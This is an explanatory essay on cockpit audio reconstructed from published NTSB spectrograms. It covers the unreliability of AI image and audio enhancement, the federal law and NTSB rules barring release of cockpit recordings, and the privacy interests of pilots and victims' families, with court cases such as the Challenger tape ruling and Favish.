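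The face circulated with a name of unclear origin. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), angry people turned on at least two men with that name, a gun-shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. Neither had any link to the shooting, and NPR and other outlets identified the agent as someone else. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement "has a tendency to hallucinate facial details". The dependence test leads to the same conclusion, because Grok would have drawn the same face whatever the shape of the agent's mouth and chin under the mask.

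Sharpening blurred images carries the same risk as reconstructing hidden ones. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, examined an AI-sharpened video still from moments before Alex Pretti was shot, also in an encounter with immigration officers. The sharpened image showed a crisp wedding band but left an officer without a head. Some viewers thought they saw a gun in Pretti's hand, although the original videos showed that an officer had already disarmed him. A missing head is an obvious error, but listeners may not notice a wrong word in a fluent sentence.

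False detail can also discredit genuine evidence. In September 2025, X users asked Grok to enhance FBI photographs of a person of interest in the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and Grok drew a different man. A sheriff's office in Utah shared one of the results as a "much clearer image". PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* recounts that other users then compared an altered picture with the suspect's mugshot and argued that the authorities had the wrong person. Similarly, somebody who finds one wrong word in a cockpit clip might dismiss the whole clip as a fake, even though its timing and pitch came from the real recording. Smits invites that conclusion by writing that the clips "falsely claim to capture the final exchanges".

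### What a listener can learn from rough audio

Listeners can add detail that a recording doesn't contain. Fraser (2017), in *'Assisting' listeners to hear words that aren't there*, played 76 people a minute of indistinct audio from a murder trial. Only one of them wrote down "Adelaide bank account", a phrase Fraser had made up to fit some of the syllables. When Fraser then asked 37 of the participants to find that phrase, all 37 reported hearing it, 25 of them definitely. The other 39 looked for a phrase from the police transcript that had helped secure the conviction and that earlier research had found inaccurate. Nobody had heard it unprompted, but 11 now heard it in the expected place. In a later paper, *'Enhancing' forensic audio*, Fraser showed that cleaning up a recording can make a misleading suggestion seem more plausible.

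People who had read the Flight 2976 transcript knew what to listen for before they played a clip. The NTSB's transcript is probably far more reliable than the one in Fraser's trial, and it may have led them to the right words. But following a clip with the transcript in mind does not show that the words are audible in it. Only listeners who have not read the transcript can test that. Expectations can also affect who seems to be speaking. *Top-down effect of dialogue coherence on perceived speaker identity* reports experiments in which listeners thought the voice had changed, though it had not, when a remark made more sense coming from somebody else.

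In the NPR story on Michigan Public, Manley said the crew sounded "a lot calmer" in the audio than in the transcript, which made them seem more professional. Part of that contrast arises because a transcript doesn't convey tone, so readers who know about the crash have to imagine it. Rough audio can correct an imagined panic if it preserves speed and pitch, because frightened people often talk faster and higher. A measured reconstruction preserves both fairly well. It is much worse at preserving a tremor or a catch in the breath, and if the chart's colours reached their limit, a raised voice may sound no louder than a normal one.

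If a trained model filled the gaps, some of the calm might have come from the model rather than the crew. Such models are often trained on recordings of people reading aloud, as PASE largely was, and may make tense speech sound more even. Manley's impression is therefore reasonable evidence that the crew did not speak in a rush or at a very high pitch, but weak evidence of how much strain they were under. Thirty seconds of an emergency also don't show how each pilot normally spoke, though NTSB staff could compare them with the earlier part of the recording.

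## What federal law and the NTSB's own rules cover

Federal law forbids the NTSB to publish any part of a cockpit recording, but neither of the two statutory sections on such recordings mentions spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. Whether the agency broke the law by posting the Flight 2976 exhibit online therefore depends on whether a spectrogram counts as part of the recording. No court is known to have ruled on this.

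### What the Board must publish and what it must withhold

The main provision is section 1114 of Title 49, the part of the U.S. Code that covers transportation. It requires the Board to give a copy of any record it has received to anyone who identifies the record and pays a reasonable cost. The section makes exceptions for trade secrets, foreign investigations, and voice and video recordings from cockpits and from surface vehicles such as trains and ships. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which generally requires federal agencies to release records on request, also limit this duty.

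Subsection (c) bars the Board from publicly disclosing "any part of a cockpit voice or video recorder recording", or any part of a transcript of what the crew and ground stations said to each other. As an exception, the Board must publish the parts of the transcript it decides are relevant. If it holds a public hearing, as it did for Flight 2976, it must publish them at the time of the hearing. Otherwise, it must publish them when most of the other factual reports go into the docket. The exception does not cover audio, even if it is relevant.

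In 2018 Congress added still images from cockpit video recorders to the material that the Board must publish if relevant. Under subsection (g), the Board must first take appropriate steps to protect any information that "readily identifies an individual, including a decedent". It could publish a frame that shows the position of a lever, for example, but would probably have to cover a pilot's face. Congress has therefore written a privacy rule for pictures taken from a recording, but only for video recordings.

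Subsection (c) did not require the Board to publish the Flight 2976 spectrograms, because they were neither a transcript nor a still from a video.

### Recordings in lawsuits

Section 1154 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code covers discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can make the other hand over evidence. A party normally cannot use discovery to get a cockpit recording, or any transcript or still image that the Board has not published. A judge can allow discovery of a recording after reviewing it in private, but only if the judge finds that the available transcript would not give the party enough information for a fair trial and that the recording is needed to provide that information. A judge can order the release of unpublished transcript only if the recording is unavailable.

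The judge must then issue a protective order that limits the use of the recording to that case and forbids sharing it with anyone who doesn't need it for the case. If the recording becomes evidence, the court must seal it.

These requests go to the recorder's owner, usually an airline, and not to the NTSB. *Written Statement of Christopher Julius* (2004), a history of these laws written for an NTSB hearing on cockpit cameras, explains that section 1114(c) bars all discovery from the agency. If a lawsuit reaches discovery while the NTSB still has the recorder, the agency can give the owner a copy of the recording to use in the case.

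Section 1154 defines "recorder", "still image" and "transcript", but neither section defines "recording".

### How the ban came about

In 1964, the Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was then called, first required cockpit voice recorders on large aircraft flown by airlines and other commercial operators. According to Julius, the agency said their only purpose was to help determine the causes of accidents. Some people urged it to prohibit every other use, but it replied that it could not bind the courts. It did let airlines install a feature that erased the whole tape.

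In 1968 the NTSB issued a regulation that kept the tapes secret and gave the public only a transcript of the relevant parts. It relied on FOIA's Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects, and on a statute that gave it a general power to withhold information harmful to a person's interests. Congress narrowed Exemption 3 in 1976, and that general power was no longer enough. The NTSB still had its secrecy policy but had effectively lost the authority to refuse a FOIA request for a tape.

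Congress restored that authority on 14 October 1982 with a clause in *Public Law 97-309*, a short act that mainly extended an aviation insurance programme. The clause required the Board to withhold cockpit recordings and transcripts "in whole or in part". The Board still had to release the relevant portions of a transcript at its public hearing, and no later than 60 days after the accident.

The ban on release by the NTSB was almost six years old when Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed in 1988, though the NPR story carried by Michigan Public traces it to that crash and many accounts date it to 1990. The law that followed the crash was the 1990 act on discovery, which became section 1154. Congress passed it largely because a Texas court had ordered Delta to give its own copy of the recording to a television station. The confusion is understandable, because the 1990 act also restated the ban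 and dropped the 60-day deadline, so that the NTSB would release transcripts with the other evidence.

In 2000 Congress extended both sets of rules to video recorders and surface vehicles. Cockpit cameras had become practical, but airlines and unions were reluctant to accept them, and the NTSB had asked Congress for the power to keep the cameras' images secret.

Most of these changes responded to a particular way a recording might become public, such as a FOIA request, a court order or a new kind of camera. None dealt with the possibility of recovering sound from a chart.

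### Whom the ban binds

The people who reconstructed and shared the Flight 2976 audio did not violate section 1114(c), although an OECD incident entry stated that they "violated federal privacy laws". The section restricts only what "the Board" may disclose, and they made the audio from a public exhibit. Nor were they parties to a lawsuit who had received the recording under a protective order. Section 1155 lists the provisions whose violation can lead to a civil penalty in aviation cases, and section 1114 is not among them. These sections do not settle whether some other law could punish people for republishing the clips.

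The NTSB has described the ban as a restriction on government. In January 2000 the television programme *Dateline NBC* broadcast part of the cockpit recording from American Airlines Flight 965, which crashed in Colombia in 1995. The recording came from unknown people outside the agency. Jim Hall, then the NTSB's chairman, called the broadcast inappropriate, but in the statement Julius quotes, he said Congress had "prohibited the government from ever releasing the audio portions".

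The NTSB's May 2026 statement was less precise. The agency said that federal law prohibits "such public release" of cockpit audio but did not say to whom the ban applies. A reader could easily conclude that the people who posted the clips had broken the law.

### What judges have decided

Exemption 3 now applies only if the other statute leaves the agency no discretion, sets particular criteria for withholding, or refers to particular types of material. Federal judges have ruled at least twice that the ban on releasing cockpit recordings qualifies.

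In the earlier case, *McGilvra v. National Transp. Safety Bd* (Carrigan, 1993), Jack McGilvra sued for a copy of the tape from United Airlines Flight 585, which crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991. He relied on both FOIA and the discovery rules that Congress had passed in 1990. Judge Carrigan upheld the NTSB's refusal. McGilvra had asked for the tape itself, so the case did not raise the question of what else might count as part of a recording.

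A case in Pennsylvania came closer to that question. The Wolk Law Firm asked the NTSB for a cockpit video that a passenger had taken with a phone. The NTSB refused, arguing that the video was a "cockpit voice or video recorder recording", and Judge Eduardo Robreno agreed. The Justice Department's summary of the ruling, *Wolk Law Firm v. NTSB* (2019), quotes him as finding that "the manner of recording is immaterial" because what mattered was the ban on disclosing recordings made of the cockpit. *Court opinions issued June 18, 2019* (Blutstein, 2019) notes another opinion two months later that again let the NTSB withhold the video.

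*Chevron and FOIA Exemption 3 Statutes*, an article on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, criticized the ruling. It argued that "cockpit voice recorder" is the industry's name for a specific device, and that if Congress had wanted to cover recordings from any device, it could have written "cockpit voice and video recordings" without the word "recorder". The article concluded that the NTSB's reading was wrong even under *Chevron* deference, by which courts then often gave agencies the benefit of the doubt on unclear statutes. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so a judge asked about spectrograms today would have to decide independently what the statute means.

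### The argument that a spectrogram is part of the recording

The case against publishing a full spectrogram, meaning one that covers most of the range of speech, can be set out in steps:

1. The Board may not publicly disclose any part of a cockpit recording.
2. A recording is the stored sound, in whatever format, and not only the original tape or memory chip.
3. A sufficiently detailed full spectrogram stores enough of that sound for ordinary software to recover recognisable speech.
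4. Publishing something from which people can readily recover part of a recording discloses that part.
5. The Board may therefore not publish such a spectrogram.

The format almost certainly doesn't matter. If the law covered only the original tape or chip, the Board could post an MP3 of the crew's voices. An MP3 is also an incomplete copy, because the encoder divides the sound into short windows, stores rounded values for the frequencies in each, and discards detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. Nobody would argue that the missing detail makes an MP3 lawful to publish. A spectrogram stores sound in a similar way, except that somebody has to estimate the phase before playing it.

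A recording contains the sound of the crew's voices as well as their words, and courts have treated that sound as information in its own right. This matters if the Board argues that its transcript had already made the words public. In a FOIA case, the tape from the space shuttle Challenger held no personal details about the astronauts. According to a Justice Department account of the decision, Judge Ginsburg still found that it contained personal information, because it would reveal "the sound and inflection of the crew's voices". That case was decided under FOIA's privacy exemption, not section 1114, so it helps only by analogy.

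Another clause in section 1114(c) gives some support to a broad reading. It confirms that the Board may refer to "recorder information" in safety recommendations at any time. If the ban covered only audio and transcripts, the Board would not have needed permission to mention an engine speed. But the clause may instead be meant to let the Board issue an urgent recommendation before it is allowed to publish the transcript.

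### Objections from the wording

The criticism of the phone-video ruling also applies here. "Recorder recording" most naturally means what the recorder made in flight, and an NTSB engineer makes the spectrogram afterwards in a laboratory. Congress used the broader word "information" in the clause on safety recommendations but "recording" in the ban. It also named "written depiction" and "still image" to address material taken from video. A judge could infer that Congress would have named charts of sound if it had meant to cover them.

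The word "part" is similarly hard to interpret. The 1982 phrase "in whole or in part" suggests an excerpt, such as ten seconds of tape, more than a measurement of the sound. On that reading, an investigator who publishes a measurement has not released part of the recording. This reasoning holds for a single engine speed, but it fails when there are enough measurements for software to turn them back into speech.

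The 1982 act also referred to recordings and transcripts "of oral communications". If that phrase applies to recordings as well as transcripts, the ban covers only recorded speech, and a chart that shows only engine sound falls outside it. The Board could not use this reading to justify releasing a chart that also contains the crew's voices.

### Objections from practice and line-drawing

The NTSB says it had published such charts for years, and Congress did not add a rule against them when it amended section 1114 in 2018. A long, open practice can suggest what officials believed a law meant. The agency's guidance, *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal*, describes the law as prohibiting the release of "any CVR tape", which is narrower than "any part" of a recording.

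That evidence is weak here. The agency's spokesperson said nobody there knew that a picture could yield audio. If so, the staff can hardly have decided that publishing recoverable speech was lawful. There is also no sign that Congress knew about the charts when it amended the section. The NTSB has not conceded that it broke the ban.

A more serious objection is that the argument could apply too broadly. If everything computed from a recording were part of that recording, the Board could not publish even a single engine speed that investigators obtained from the sound, except in a safety recommendation.

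The argument above avoids this result by making legality depend on whether people can recover speech from a chart. But that depends on the software available. A chart that was lawful to publish in one decade might become unlawful in the next, even though neither the chart nor the statute changed. NTSB staff would have to test each chart instead of checking it against a fixed list, and they could make honest mistakes.

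### From one number to an audio file

One way to draw the line is to ask whether the published item would have been different if the crew had spoken differently, as with the clips.

| Published item | What somebody could recover | Is it part of the recording? |
|---|---|---|
| One engine-speed figure | At most, a steady tone | Almost certainly not |
| The trace of one tone | That tone as it rises and falls | Probably not |
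| A narrow-band chart | The tone, when people spoke, and perhaps some words | Depends on the band |
| A full spectrogram | Recognisable speech, if the image is detailed enough | Probably |
| An audio file | The recording | Yes |

If an engine's fan has 40 blades and turns 50 times a second, the blades produce a tone of 2,000 hertz. An investigator who finds that tone on the recording can divide 2,000 by 40 and report a speed of 50 turns a second, or 3,000 revolutions a minute, without using anything the crew said.

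A trace of the tone over several seconds reproduces one cockpit sound, so a very literal reading of "any part" might include it. But the trace contains none of the crew's voices if the investigator draws only the tone and leaves out the surrounding pixels.

A narrow-band chart is harder to classify. If it runs from 1,900 to 2,100 hertz, it includes the tone and a thin slice of any speech in the cockpit, which is enough to show when people were speaking. Whether that slice contains intelligible words depends on the band's position and width, and the NTSB would have to try a reconstruction to find out.

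Different words or voices would visibly change a full spectrogram. The argument that such a spectrogram is part of the recording is stronger than the objections, because the Board could otherwise publish recoverable speech by using an unusual format. A judge who focused on the phrase "recorder recording" could still decide that it is not. The circulating clips are good evidence that the Flight 2976 spectrogram was detailed enough for speech to be recovered.

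The answer also affects whether people can get the charts. If a full spectrogram is part of the recording, the NTSB must withhold it. If it is not, anyone can request it under FOIA, and the NTSB cannot refuse simply because withholding it seems safer. It would need another exemption, such as the one for personal privacy.

### The NTSB's handbook for cockpit recordings

The agency's internal rules were strict about recordings and transcripts but much less specific about charts. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* (2019) is a staff guide without the force of a regulation. It gives only four people automatic permission to listen to a recording: the recorder specialist, the investigator in charge, and the directors of two NTSB offices. Everyone who listens must sign a log. Staff who release information without permission face disciplinary action.

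To prepare a transcript, the NTSB usually brings in a small group from outside the agency, which normally includes one representative each from the FAA, the aircraft's manufacturer, the operator and the pilots' union. Members must sign a nondisclosure agreement, and anyone who breaks it can be dismissed from the investigation and may face legal action. They cannot discuss the recording outside the listening room, even during a break, and the group's chairman collects and destroys all notes at the end of the meeting. In 2004, according to Julius, participants could not bring electronic devices into the laboratory, but under the 2019 handbook they can consult manuals on a phone, though not make calls or send texts.

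Draft transcripts get similar protection. Staff may never play a recording over the telephone, email its contents, or send electronic copies of an unreleased transcript. If an investigator in a regional office needs the transcript, the specialist mails it in a sealed envelope with tracking, and the investigator must lock it away and later return it. Before publication, the two directors review the transcript and can remove swearing and irrelevant conversation. The docket system holds only a placeholder until the transcript is published.

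The handbook's four-paragraph section on sound spectrum studies covers what such a study can reveal (including engine speeds and the aircraft's ground speed), who decides whether to carry one out, the choice of a specialist, the use of outside experts and the need to issue a report. It contains no instructions to check whether the report's images contain speech, to limit the frequencies shown, or to test before release whether an image can be turned back into sound. The handbook's section on public release covers only the factual report and transcript, not the sound spectrum study.

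Under more general rules, all staff who learn what a recording contains must obey the nondisclosure laws. The closest thing to a specific safeguard is a rule requiring the two directors' approval before staff "recreate portions of the CVR recording or transcript" in their reports. That rule appears among the restrictions on taking a transcript out of the listening room before its public release, so a specialist preparing a chart of an engine sound might reasonably have thought it didn't apply.

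The table of contents in the November 2001 edition of the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* lists no section on sound spectrum studies. By December 2019, the date of the latest known edition, the agency had given the studies their own section but had not added a release check. Knudson, the NTSB spokesman, told NPR that the agency had "evaluated additional safeguards" while the dockets were offline, but he did not say what they were.

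## What the privacy of cockpit recordings protects

According to CNN's report on the Flight 2976 clips, cockpit recordings are kept secret out of respect for the victims and their families. Jennifer Homendy defended the secrecy on broader grounds, and the ban on release protects four interests. Pilots have an interest in privacy as workers because a microphone records them all day. A dead pilot may have a claim to dignity, and the family has an interest in grieving privately. Investigators need evidence and cooperation.

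A case may involve only some of these interests. The pilots of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 survived their crash in 1988, so the later broadcast of their cockpit tape humiliated living employees. The crew of the space shuttle Challenger died in 1986, so no employer could discipline them, and the lawsuit over their tape centered on their families' privacy. The Flight 2976 clips involve all four interests, because the pilots died, their families and colleagues are alive, and the NTSB had not finished its investigation.

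### The bargain with pilots

The cockpit microphone usually sits on the overhead panel between the two pilots. The recorder starts when the aircraft gets power and runs until the power goes off, so it picks up weekend plans and complaints about the company as well as checklists. The unions' case for secrecy goes roughly like this:

1. Pilots have to work under a microphone that also picks up their private conversations.
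2. They put up with it because investigators use the recordings only to find out why accidents happen.
3. Broadcasting a recording, or using it to punish a pilot, serves some other purpose.
4. Pilots who expect that to happen will speak less freely or find ways to defeat the recorder, which will make flying less safe.
5. The recordings should therefore stay secret, even when the public would like to hear them.

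The first three steps are about fairness. Someone who gives up privacy for one purpose can fairly complain if others use the recording for another, whether or not anyone's behaviour changes. Step 4 is a prediction, so it needs evidence.

The strongest objection is that pilots never made a bargain, since the government ordered recorders into the cockpit and, in 1964, declined to rule out other uses of the tapes. However, a reader commenting on *FAA Extends Cockpit Voice Recorder Rule To 25 Hours, Despite Pilot Pushback*, a post on the travel blog One Mile at a Time, wrote that the authorities had promised never to release the recordings to the public.

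Pilots can still offer cooperation in return for privacy, because a regulator can install a microphone but cannot make a first officer think aloud. After an incident that leaves the aircraft intact, investigators also depend on the crew to switch off the recorder before it records over the evidence.

### Two broadcasts and a longer recorder

Shortly before Flight 1141 took off from Dallas, its crew joked about the flight attendants' dating habits and about getting the remarks on the recorder in case they crashed, according to the NPR story carried by Michigan Public. The plane crashed, killing fourteen people, because the pilots had not set the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. A Texas judge later ordered the release of the tape, which also contained screams.

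In August 1989 the NTSB's five members voted unanimously to express regret at the judge's order. They condemned the broadcast as "lurid entertainment" and a threat to the Board's work (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The Board thereby sided with the FAA and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest American pilots' union, which wanted a law against such releases. *Release of Air Crash Tapes Opposed*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the Board also said secrecy was in the interest of safety, so it relied on the prediction in step 4 as well as on decency. Neither news item mentions any evidence for that prediction.

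The following year, Congress restricted the use of lawsuits to obtain recordings, but *Dateline NBC* still broadcast part of the American Airlines Flight 965 recording in 2000. The tape came from outside the NTSB, so no rule on what the agency may publish could have prevented the broadcast.

The unions raised the same weakness when the FAA proposed longer recordings. *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), which took effect on 2 February, raises the minimum recording time from 2 hours to 25 on newly built aircraft that must carry a recorder. A full recorder records over its oldest sound. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft before it began to climb. By the time the airline understood how serious the incident was, the recorder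 had erased the crew's conversation. The NTSB listed 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and by January 2024 it had investigated at least 14 more.

The extra cost is at most about $5,200 per recorder. Congress had already required 25 hours of recording on airliners built from May 2025 and gave airlines until May 2030 to refit existing fleets. For some other new aircraft, the requirement starts on 2 February 2027, as the FAA (2026) reminded operators in August.

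A 25-hour recording can cover several flights and more than one crew. People investigating one pilot's mistake may therefore hear the conversation of other pilots who had an uneventful trip the previous day. Of the 114 comments the FAA received, 37 raised privacy.

ALPA wanted more protection before recordings were lengthened, though it did not reject longer recordings. AVweb's *Mixed Reaction To 25-Hour CVR Rule* lists the union's proposals: the NTSB would keep the recordings indefinitely, the airline would get the recorder back with its contents permanently deleted, and the use of recordings in disciplinary cases would be limited. According to Flying's *FAA Proposes Extending Cockpit Voice Recording to 25 Hours*, the union's president argued that current law binds the NTSB but "does not prevent airlines or others from disclosing that information".

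The Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations opposed the rule outright, mainly because police and other outsiders might misuse recordings. The Independent Pilots Association, which JDA Solutions' *In PRAISE of ALPA's positive contribution to the 25 hour CVR proposal* identifies as the union of UPS's pilots, also opposed it outright and told the FAA that other countries were using recordings to prosecute crews, contrary to the international standards on accident investigation.

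The FAA replied that its regulations forbid it from using recordings to fine pilots or take action against their licences, and that nobody had reported it misusing one. But the FAA has no control over a recording once the recorder returns to its owner, and it told pilots to raise that problem with the airlines. The government made the recordings more than twelve times as long without adding the protections ALPA had requested. Step 2 of the unions' argument describes how the NTSB and the FAA treat recordings, but federal law does not place the same limits on everyone who holds one.

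### Evidence that disclosure changes behaviour

Four individuals and the Teamsters union told the FAA that longer recordings would make crews less willing to talk. They were worried about crew resource management, in which everyone in the cockpit shares information and questions one another's decisions. Pilots who fear that an employer will misinterpret a remark may censor themselves, and people could die if someone hesitates to give a warning. The FAA's account of these comments contains no measurements, and in its reply the agency did not address whether crews would say less.

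Good evidence would be hard to collect. A researcher would want recordings of ordinary flights from before and after a famous disclosure, such as the Delta broadcast. But recorders in the 1980s typically held 30 minutes, so conversations from uneventful flights were soon overwritten. The recordings that investigators keep come from accidents and incidents, which are a poor sample of normal conversation.

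The crew on the Delta tape knew about the recorder, joked that somebody would listen to it after a crash, and kept talking. This is slight evidence that knowing about the microphone does not by itself silence people. It is little help in judging the effect of a broadcast, because nobody had yet played that crew's voices on television.

A recorder on an undamaged aircraft keeps running while the power is on, so the evidence is lost unless the crew switches it off. When a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, the crew did not secure the recorder. The article that JDA Solutions reprinted calls this a common mistake after an unusual event. Some crews may have let a recording run out to protect themselves, but the count of 28 or more overwritten recordings doesn't show how many did so and how many forgot. A 25-hour recorder makes both kinds of loss less likely.

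The clearest example of pilots withholding evidence because of recording happened outside the cockpit. In 2023 an American Airlines Boeing 777 crossed a runway at New York's JFK airport while another flight was taking off. The crew continued across the Atlantic, which left no usable cockpit audio. According to the same article, they later refused an interview with the NTSB because investigators would record it. This case gives only limited support to step 4, because people facing questions about a known mistake have more reason to be guarded than a crew on a routine flight.

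The prediction is plausible, but the unions have not shown that it is true. If it is, pilots' fear of discipline probably matters more than their fear of being broadcast, because a pilot is far more likely to face an employer's questions than to die in a crash that makes the news.

### Unprofessional crews and cockpit cameras

Critics say secrecy mainly protects crews who behave badly. The travel blog One Mile at a Time argued that some pilots do not want investigators to hear what they said before an incident, and compared cockpit recorders with police body cameras. *Exposed*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, accused the unions of putting pay before safety and said that none of the arguments against longer recordings was about safety. That last claim is wrong, because the Teamsters' argument about self-censorship was about safety.

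Flight 1141 seems to be the critics' best case, because the pilots chatted before take-off and had not set the wing flaps. But investigators had the tape whether or not broadcasters could play it. The law already required the NTSB to publish the relevant parts of the transcript, so the broadcast mostly added the sound of the voices and the screams.

The criticism applies more strongly to other parts of the system. The public cannot check what NTSB directors cut from a transcript as irrelevant. The FAA's ban on using recordings for penalties may also let a careless pilot keep a licence if there is no other evidence. Accepting that risk in exchange for pilots' cooperation is justified only if the cooperation produces a larger gain in safety, which depends on step 4, for which evidence is missing.

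Cockpit cameras would make the trade-off harder. The NTSB has long wanted video recorders, and pilots have opposed them. The issue returned after Air India Flight 171 lost power just after take-off and crashed, because people disagree about whether a pilot deliberately cut off the engines or a technical failure was to blame. One Mile at a Time claimed that a video would have settled the matter in "a split second".

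A cockpit video might well show whether a hand moved a control, which sound alone may not reveal. It would be less useful for showing whether the person acted by mistake or on purpose. It could also record a pilot's face at the moment of death, so a leaked video would be worse than leaked audio. Congress wrote secrecy rules for cockpit video in 2000, but they did not persuade pilots to accept it. One reason may be that American law does not control what happens to a recording after a crash in another country.

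### What people owe the dead

The argument from dignity starts from the idea that people have an interest in not becoming a spectacle. Most people think this interest still counts after death, as their attitude to corpses shows. A recording of someone's last seconds exposes a moment they could neither prepare for nor choose to share, so playing it for a curious public wrongs them even if no relative ever hears it.

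One objection is that the dead cannot be embarrassed or hurt, and only the living have interests. American information law is largely consistent with this view. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Rules for "Survivor Privacy" in Favish* (2004) advises agencies that a person's privacy rights end at death and that heirs cannot inherit them.

The argument can instead rest on the interests of living pilots. A living pilot can care what strangers will hear after a crash, just as people care whether others will follow their wills. A promise of secrecy gives that pilot some peace of mind now, and breaking it after one pilot's death makes it less credible to the rest. On this view, protecting the dignity of the dead is largely part of keeping the bargain with living crews.

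### The Challenger tape

The fullest judicial discussion of what a voice adds to a transcript comes from a lawsuit over a tape of the space shuttle Challenger's crew. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. About six weeks later, NASA recovered the tape from the ocean floor. The New York Times requested a transcript and a copy of the tape under FOIA. NASA released the transcript but withheld the tape, saying that the families would suffer if they heard the astronauts' voices.

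NASA relied on FOIA's Exemption 6, which covers "personnel and medical files and similar files" if releasing them would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy. A judge has to decide whether the record is a "similar file" and, if it is, weigh privacy against the public interest. The trial court held in 1987 that the tape was not a similar file and ordered its release. A three-judge panel agreed, but the full appeals court then reheard the case.

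The D.C. Circuit reversed the result by six votes to five in *New York Times Company v. National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (1990). Douglas Ginsburg, writing for the majority, began with a Supreme Court ruling that information need not be intimate to pass the first test, as long as it "applies to a particular individual". The newspaper had said it wanted the tape because a transcript could not convey the astronauts' inflections. Ginsburg used this argument against the newspaper, reasoning that if a listener could learn something from the inflections that the words did not convey, the tape contained additional information about particular people. He compared a transcript to the libretto of a Verdi opera, which is no substitute for hearing the opera.

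Harry Edwards wrote the dissent, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice. He accepted that a voice can convey personal information but denied that this tape did. He saw the astronauts as the tape's authors and the operation of the shuttle as its subject. He argued that if information about authors counted, almost every government file would pass the first test, making it useless, because every letter reveals something about its author's education and care. He allowed that protecting the tape might be better policy but said Congress would have to change the law.

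The majority answered that a record has no single subject. NASA had recovered the tape to find out what the crew knew, which made the crew at least as much its subject as the machine. The majority also thought the second test would reject trivial claims, such as a civil servant's embarrassment about a clumsy sentence. This second point is the better reply to Edwards, because a record that passes the first test only has to have its privacy claim considered. The agency may still have to release it.

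The two sides disagreed less about emergencies. The majority cited the 1967 fire that killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 spacecraft. Newspapers had published a description of the voices on the tape, and Edwards agreed that those voices revealed "profoundly" personal information. He thought Challenger was different because the Apollo fire lasted long enough for the crew to become the subject of the recording, whereas Challenger was destroyed too suddenly for that to happen.

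The case then went back to the trial court to weigh the families' privacy against the public interest in disclosure. In *New York Times Co. v. NASA* (1991), Judge Norma Holloway Johnson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for NASA. She reasoned that the astronauts' words were technical and already public, but that "how the astronauts said what they did" was a private matter for their families. Releasing the tape would expose the families to calls from reporters and to hearing the voices whenever somebody played it near them.

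But she found that releasing the tape would serve almost no public interest. NASA staff who had listened to it swore that the only background sound was the solid rocket boosters. She wrote that even if a change of tone showed that the astronauts knew they were about to die, it would reveal nothing about how NASA operated.

That last step is open to question. What a crew knew, and when, can affect whether warning or escape equipment would have helped, and a space agency chooses that equipment. But this tape stopped when the shuttle lost power, so it could not show what happened to the crew afterwards. The ruling ended the lawsuit, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1992).

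### The family's own privacy

The Supreme Court later agreed that relatives have a privacy interest of their own. Allan Favish, a lawyer, wanted photographs of the body of Vincent Foster, deputy counsel to President Clinton. Five investigations had found that Foster killed himself, but Favish did not believe them. He argued that the pictures contained no information about Foster's family, so the family had no privacy interest in them.

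The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *National Archives and Records Administration v. Favish* (2004). Justice Kennedy wrote that Foster's relatives were seeking "their own refuge from a sensation-seeking culture", not defending his reputation. Foster's sister had told the trial court that a photograph already leaked to the press gave her nightmares and insomnia. The justices drew on long traditions of letting families control burial and images of the dead, and cited the 1991 Challenger ruling with approval.

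The reasoning is that relatives have a right to mourn without public intrusion, and that images or sounds of the death intrude even if the relatives do not appear in them. The government should therefore not release such material unless the public has a good enough reason to see or hear it.

The hardest problem for this argument is the standard of proof that came with it. Under *Favish*, someone who seeks such records to expose official wrongdoing must first produce evidence that would lead a reasonable person to believe the wrongdoing might have occurred, but the withheld record may be the best source of that evidence. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists' access to information, called the decision painful for reporters because they have to follow leads that may come to nothing. The justices' practical reason for being strict was that FOIA has no way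 to release a record to one person without releasing it to everyone.

*Favish* does not apply directly to the NTSB's recordings. It concerned Exemption 7(C), which covers law-enforcement records and makes withholding easier than Exemption 6 does. For cockpit audio, Congress went further and barred the NTSB from releasing it, without any weighing of interests. The ban applies even if a pilot's family wants the public to hear the recording, or if the pilot has no surviving relatives, so family privacy cannot explain the whole ban.

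### The needs of the investigation

Investigators have a separate reason for secrecy. Cockpit sounds are often ambiguous, and specialists have to compare them with other evidence to work out what they mean. If the audio is public, witnesses may adjust their memories to fit it, and the airline, the manufacturer and the union may start defending a version of events before the analysis is complete. Crews who distrust the process may also cooperate less in the next investigation.

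But most of these dangers end with the investigation, while the ban on release has no end date. Fear of influencing witnesses cannot justify withholding a tape from a crash that the NTSB explained decades ago. Only the prediction about future crews could support permanent secrecy, and that again depends on how pilots actually behave. Before the final report, the published transcript can also encourage people to take sides, though audio makes this worse because listeners tend to trust what they hear.

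### Applying this to the Flight 2976 clips

The majority's reasoning in the Challenger case fits the clips well. The transcript already contained the words, so the main new information about the crew was how they sounded. Even the dissenters might have agreed, because the crew were responding to a disaster as it developed, which is closer to Apollo 1 than to Edwards's description of Challenger.

This holds only if the inflections came from the recording rather than from a model filling the gaps. But a relative who recognises the voice cannot tell which parts are real, so the false parts may be just as painful to hear.

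The public interest in disclosure is somewhat stronger than it was for Challenger. NASA's listeners reported no background sounds except the boosters, while the Flight 2976 recording contains the unexplained ringing, which an outside engineer might have a useful idea about. But nobody needs to hear the pilots to study the ringing, so it is a reason to publish information about that sound but not the pilots' voices.

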